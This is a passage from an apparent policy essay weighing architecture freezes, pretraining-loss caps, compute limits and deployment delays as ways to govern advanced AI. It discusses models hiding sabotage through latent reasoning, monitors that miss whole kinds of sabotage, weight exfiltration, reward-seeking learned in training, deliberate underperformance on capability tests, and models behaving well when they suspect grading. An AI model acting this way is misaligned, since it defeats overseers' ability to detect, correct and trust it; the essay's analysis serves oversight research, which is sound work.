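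But a freeze would more likely delay dangerous capability than prevent it. Suppose dangerous capability is three years away at the current pace. If architecture supplies 17% of progress, the illustrative share used earlier, a freeze extends the wait to 3 ÷ 0.83, or about 3.6 years. If architecture supplies 72%, the transformer's estimated share of the gains from 2012 to 2023, the wait grows to almost 11 years. A freeze would prevent dangerous capability only if it required some ability that no approved design could acquire, whatever its data and training. Learning a new job from very few examples might be such an ability, but even then a developer could often compensate by paying for more examples.

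### Whether architectures are value-neutral

Pope gives the fullest defence of the idea that a model's dispositions come mainly from its training data, in a summary of GPT-4-era work with Dudney and Engeler. The three divide improvements into better training data and better training algorithms. They count architectures, optimizers, loss functions and settings such as the learning rate as algorithms. They tentatively believe that improvement from data is riskier than improvement from algorithms, for three reasons.

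Pope and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, and that architecture is likely to be "value neutral", meaning that it doesn't favour particular values or objectives. An LSTM may be worse than a transformer at picking up a pattern from its prompt, but they see no reason to expect it to be more hostile or more biased. Similarly, they attribute people's values to experience and the brain's reward circuitry, not to the relative sizes of brain regions. They add that human values now change mostly through culture rather than through evolution of how brains learn.

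Another reason they give is that AI systems would take over the data work first, which made supervising that work more urgent. Language models were then far from human level at AI research but already at or above it on many simple data-curation tasks.

Pope and colleagues think new algorithms are unlikely to break existing alignment techniques. They expect that a model using Hyena, a replacement for attention, would still respond to training on human feedback, though it might need some "very annoying" tuning. They want experiments that combine new capability methods with alignment methods and measure the extra effort needed to make them work together.

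The point about timing no longer holds, because automated researchers now design architectures as well as datasets. It was only a reason to study data first, so dropping it does not make changes to architecture any riskier.

The neutrality claim is more convincing for architecture than for the other things Pope and colleagues call algorithms. In the experiments of Roe and colleagues, traits mostly persisted or faded under ordinary fine-tuning but often grew under preference training, so the choice of training method was not neutral. The comparison with people has a similar problem, because reward circuitry is classed as data in it, but the closest equivalent in an AI system is the grader in a reinforcement-learning environment. Both points make an architecture-only restriction look weaker, because it would fix the most neutral part of the process and leave developers free to change graders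 and loss functions.

Suppose a developer trains a transformer and a recurrent network on each of two datasets. In one dataset, assistants admit when a repair has failed, and in the other they claim it worked. The table gives invented figures for how often each of the four models falsely claims success after a failure.

| Architecture | Trained on honest examples | Trained on dishonest examples |
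|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4% | 46% |
| Recurrent network | 7% | 41% |

Changing the data moves the rate by 42 points for the transformer and 34 for the recurrent network. Changing the architecture moves it by only 3 to 5 points, and not always in the same direction. The neutrality claim predicts this kind of result. Most of the experiments on dispositions described earlier varied only the training of a single network. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, used the same network throughout when they cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Comparing architectures takes much more compute, because each new one needs its own pretraining run.

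The result also depends on which datasets and networks the developer picks. Data would look unimportant if the two datasets were nearly identical, and very different networks could make architecture look decisive. Suppose the recurrent network loses track of early instructions during long tasks and deletes files that the user asked it to keep. The architecture has then caused worse behaviour. But the developer can repeat the instruction just before the deletion, and if the network then keeps the files, it deleted them earlier because of poor memory rather than a disposition to ignore the user.

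A more difficult objection is that the design of a network might affect which motive the model learns. Training examples usually fit several motives, and Li and colleagues showed that documents read earlier in training can determine which one the model learns. The network's design might do this too, by making some rules easier to learn than others. For instance, working out what a grader rewards may take several steps of reasoning, so a network with a built-in loop might learn to do it more easily than a shallow one. This is speculation, but the case for neutrality does not rule it out.

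The argument that restricting architecture alone is not enough can hold even if architecture is not neutral. It requires only that data and training can turn an acceptable disposition into a dangerous one while the architecture stays fixed. The o3 experiments are fairly direct evidence of movement in that direction, since reward-seeking grew between stages of a single training run.

### When an architecture hides values

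Latent reasoning is the hardest case for Pope and colleagues. Suppose two models have learned the same values from the same data, and each attempts sabotage in 50 of 10,000 tasks. One reasons in text, and a monitor catches 40 of its attempts. The other reasons in its internal activations, so the monitor can check only its actions and catches 10. The first model succeeds 10 times and the second 40 times. An architecture can therefore have no effect on a model's values and still matter a great deal for safety.

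The argument about alignment techniques overlooks that people could not monitor a latent-reasoning model by reading its reasoning, which isn't written out as text. Training on human feedback would probably still work, because it scores the model's answers.

Over several generations, the values might also diverge. A developer who misses 40 of 50 sabotage attempts has fewer chances to correct the training that caused them, and may reuse the same data and graders for the next model. The architecture would then affect dispositions indirectly, by limiting what the developer can see and fix.

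### Whether the remaining tools are good enough

A ban on latent reasoning can keep a model's reasoning in text, but the text can still become less informative. This has already happened with OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Pope and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics leads a model to make more mistakes in its chain of thought while its final answers become more accurate. This makes the written steps a worse guide to how the model reached its answer.

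Developers can also make a model's chain of thought less trustworthy by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes repeated failures to keep chains of thought out of training. Redwood thinks the main consequence so far is somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning of models that aren't very dangerous anyway. The same mistake would matter much more with a model that could do serious damage, and an inspector who checked only the model's architecture would not detect it.

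One might reply that a monitor doesn't have to catch every sabotage attempt. If it catches 20% of attempts and a model makes 20, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The developer can then investigate, retrain the model and look for similar cases.

That calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of discovery. Suppose instead that the monitor always catches one-fifth of the kinds of sabotage and never catches the rest. A model that has learned one kind then has an 80% chance of never being caught, however often it repeats that kind. Training could easily produce this pattern, because it changes a model's habits across many tasks at once. Some actions, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server, also need to succeed only once. The reply therefore works for frequent, varied and minor misbehaviour, but not for a rare and serious act.

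### What an insufficient rule can still do

A rule that doesn't limit how capable models eventually become can still delay progress and preserve oversight. In the earlier example, a freeze delayed dangerous capability by about seven months even when architecture supplied only 17% of progress. In the sabotage example, a ban on latent reasoning would have stopped 30 attempts without improving the model's values.

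These two benefits call for different rules. To keep reasoning in text, a regulator only needs to exclude designs that allow long hidden reasoning, so developers could still invent more efficient forms of attention. A list that also freezes every other part of the design would mainly add delay.

Some of the delay could later disappear. Larsen and colleagues warn that a cap on pretraining performance would leave companies with a stock of unused discoveries, often called an overhang. Another developer could steal these discoveries, or a company could apply them all at once if the rule lapsed. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised a similar concern in its response to the proposal, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

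An architecture freeze would create the same problem if researchers kept studying new designs without using them. With architecture supplying 17% of progress, three years of unused designs would equal about half a year of normal progress. This backlog would be smaller if the rule also stopped the research, or if the best designs looked unimpressive until someone trained them at full scale. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. When the freeze ended, developers would at worst catch up to where they would have been anyway, but the sudden jump would leave less time to test each new model.

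### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently debated limiting another single quantity. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques merely use intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. On this view, prediction quality is the natural quantity to track.

The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when pretraining loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and expects today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well by then. Developers would therefore agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such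 as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Later limits would have their own milestones.

Kaplan replies mainly that loss doesn't capture some gains in capability, such as those that separate o3 from GPT-4o. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.90 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, so a minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

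Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company that could no longer improve its base model might use more environments and have less time to check each one.

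Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. Larsen and colleagues accept that developers could use post-training to get around the limit, but see this as a reason to add more limits later. Kaplan doesn't oppose using loss either, and suggests also measuring capability after post-training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They therefore disagree mostly about whether a limit on loss is worth adopting before the other limits are ready. It probably is if developers treat it as provisional, but not if it would replace work on the others.

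Davidmanheim raises the separate problem that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with −ln p summing to 900 over all its tokens. If the first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second company appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although its model is no better at prediction. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

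OpenAI staff quickly answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. A regulator could indeed make it easily by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts. Davidmanheim's complaint is more about fairness. On this view, a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting. A list of approved architectures would cause a similar dispute, because every company would want its own designs on the list.

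An architecture limit would probably also shift effort towards reinforcement learning, but less strongly than a loss limit would. Suppose a developer spends 20% of its research effort on architecture, 40% on pretraining data and 40% on post-training. If an architecture freeze makes it divide the architecture share equally between the other two, post-training rises to 50%. If a loss limit leaves it little reason to improve architecture or pretraining data, post-training could rise to nearly 100%.

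Better pretraining data lowers loss, however, and models with lower loss tend to reason better without writing anything down, which makes them harder to monitor. An architecture limit would therefore push developers partly towards more reinforcement learning and partly towards base models that are harder to monitor. A loss limit would restrain the move towards such base models but make the push towards reinforcement learning much stronger.

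### Restrictions on compute and the use of new models

Rules that target one route to better AI can also become outdated. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observes that the AI laws then being drafted in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the way to more advanced AI. Companies were already turning to inference-time reasoning instead.

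A limit on research compute is harder to get around in this way, because experiments on architectures, data and environments all draw on the same budget. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to about a fifth and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI research) by a year. They don't expect that to be enough on its own, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Some work would also be hard for auditors to classify. A better grader, for example,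 can count as safety research and still make the next model more capable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting how companies use new models. As Faisal describes it, a company would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The delay would slow the feedback loop whether the new ability came from architecture, data or reinforcement learning. Companies could still use older models for the research during the delay.

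### What regulators could add to an architecture limit

A list of approved training methods would cover some of the changes that an architecture limit misses. It could forbid rewards based on the chain of thought, or require each generation of preference training to start from an early copy of the weights. But the same method can produce very different dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on two datasets and got misbehaviour rates of 15% and about 1%, a difference that a list of methods would not capture. Approving a method also doesn't guarantee that a company will apply it correctly, as the accidents at Anthropic show. A slow approval process could also delay useful safety methods, such as training that makes chains of thought more informative.

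Records of data and environments would help investigators find causes. If an environment turned out to reward cheating, a developer could identify every model trained in it and every dataset built from those models' outputs. Records are less useful for discovering the fault. Suppose a company has 2,000 environments, 20 of them flawed, and an auditor examines 100 at random. On average the auditor would find one flawed environment, with about a 36% chance of finding none. Even a complete inspection of the data could miss a trait that passes from a teacher model to a student model through sequences of numbers.

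Capability thresholds have the advantage of applying however a developer produced the gain. A threshold could require stronger security or outside approval once a model can do a certain amount of AI research by itself. The measurement has to include the scaffold, which can change a model's score a great deal, and it has to keep up as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model could stay below a threshold by deliberately underperforming, and even an accurate score would not measure what the model tends to do with its abilities.

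Measurements inside the companies could supplement these tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic would monitor such figures. The public may still see little of the evidence, as happened with METR's redacted assessment.

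Of all these additions, only behavioural tests of each successor examine dispositions directly. Their main weakness is that they can miss rare behaviour. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 of them. The tests also have to resemble real use, and a developer would need to repeat them as an agent's memory and scaffold change.

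Models that recognize tests are a more serious problem, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. More tests of the same kind won't help if a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being graded. An architectural rule that keeps reasoning in text would be useful, because testers can sometimes see in the chain of thought that the model suspects a test and discount the result. When the chain of thought doesn't mention the test, testers need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or experiments that change what it believes about its grader.
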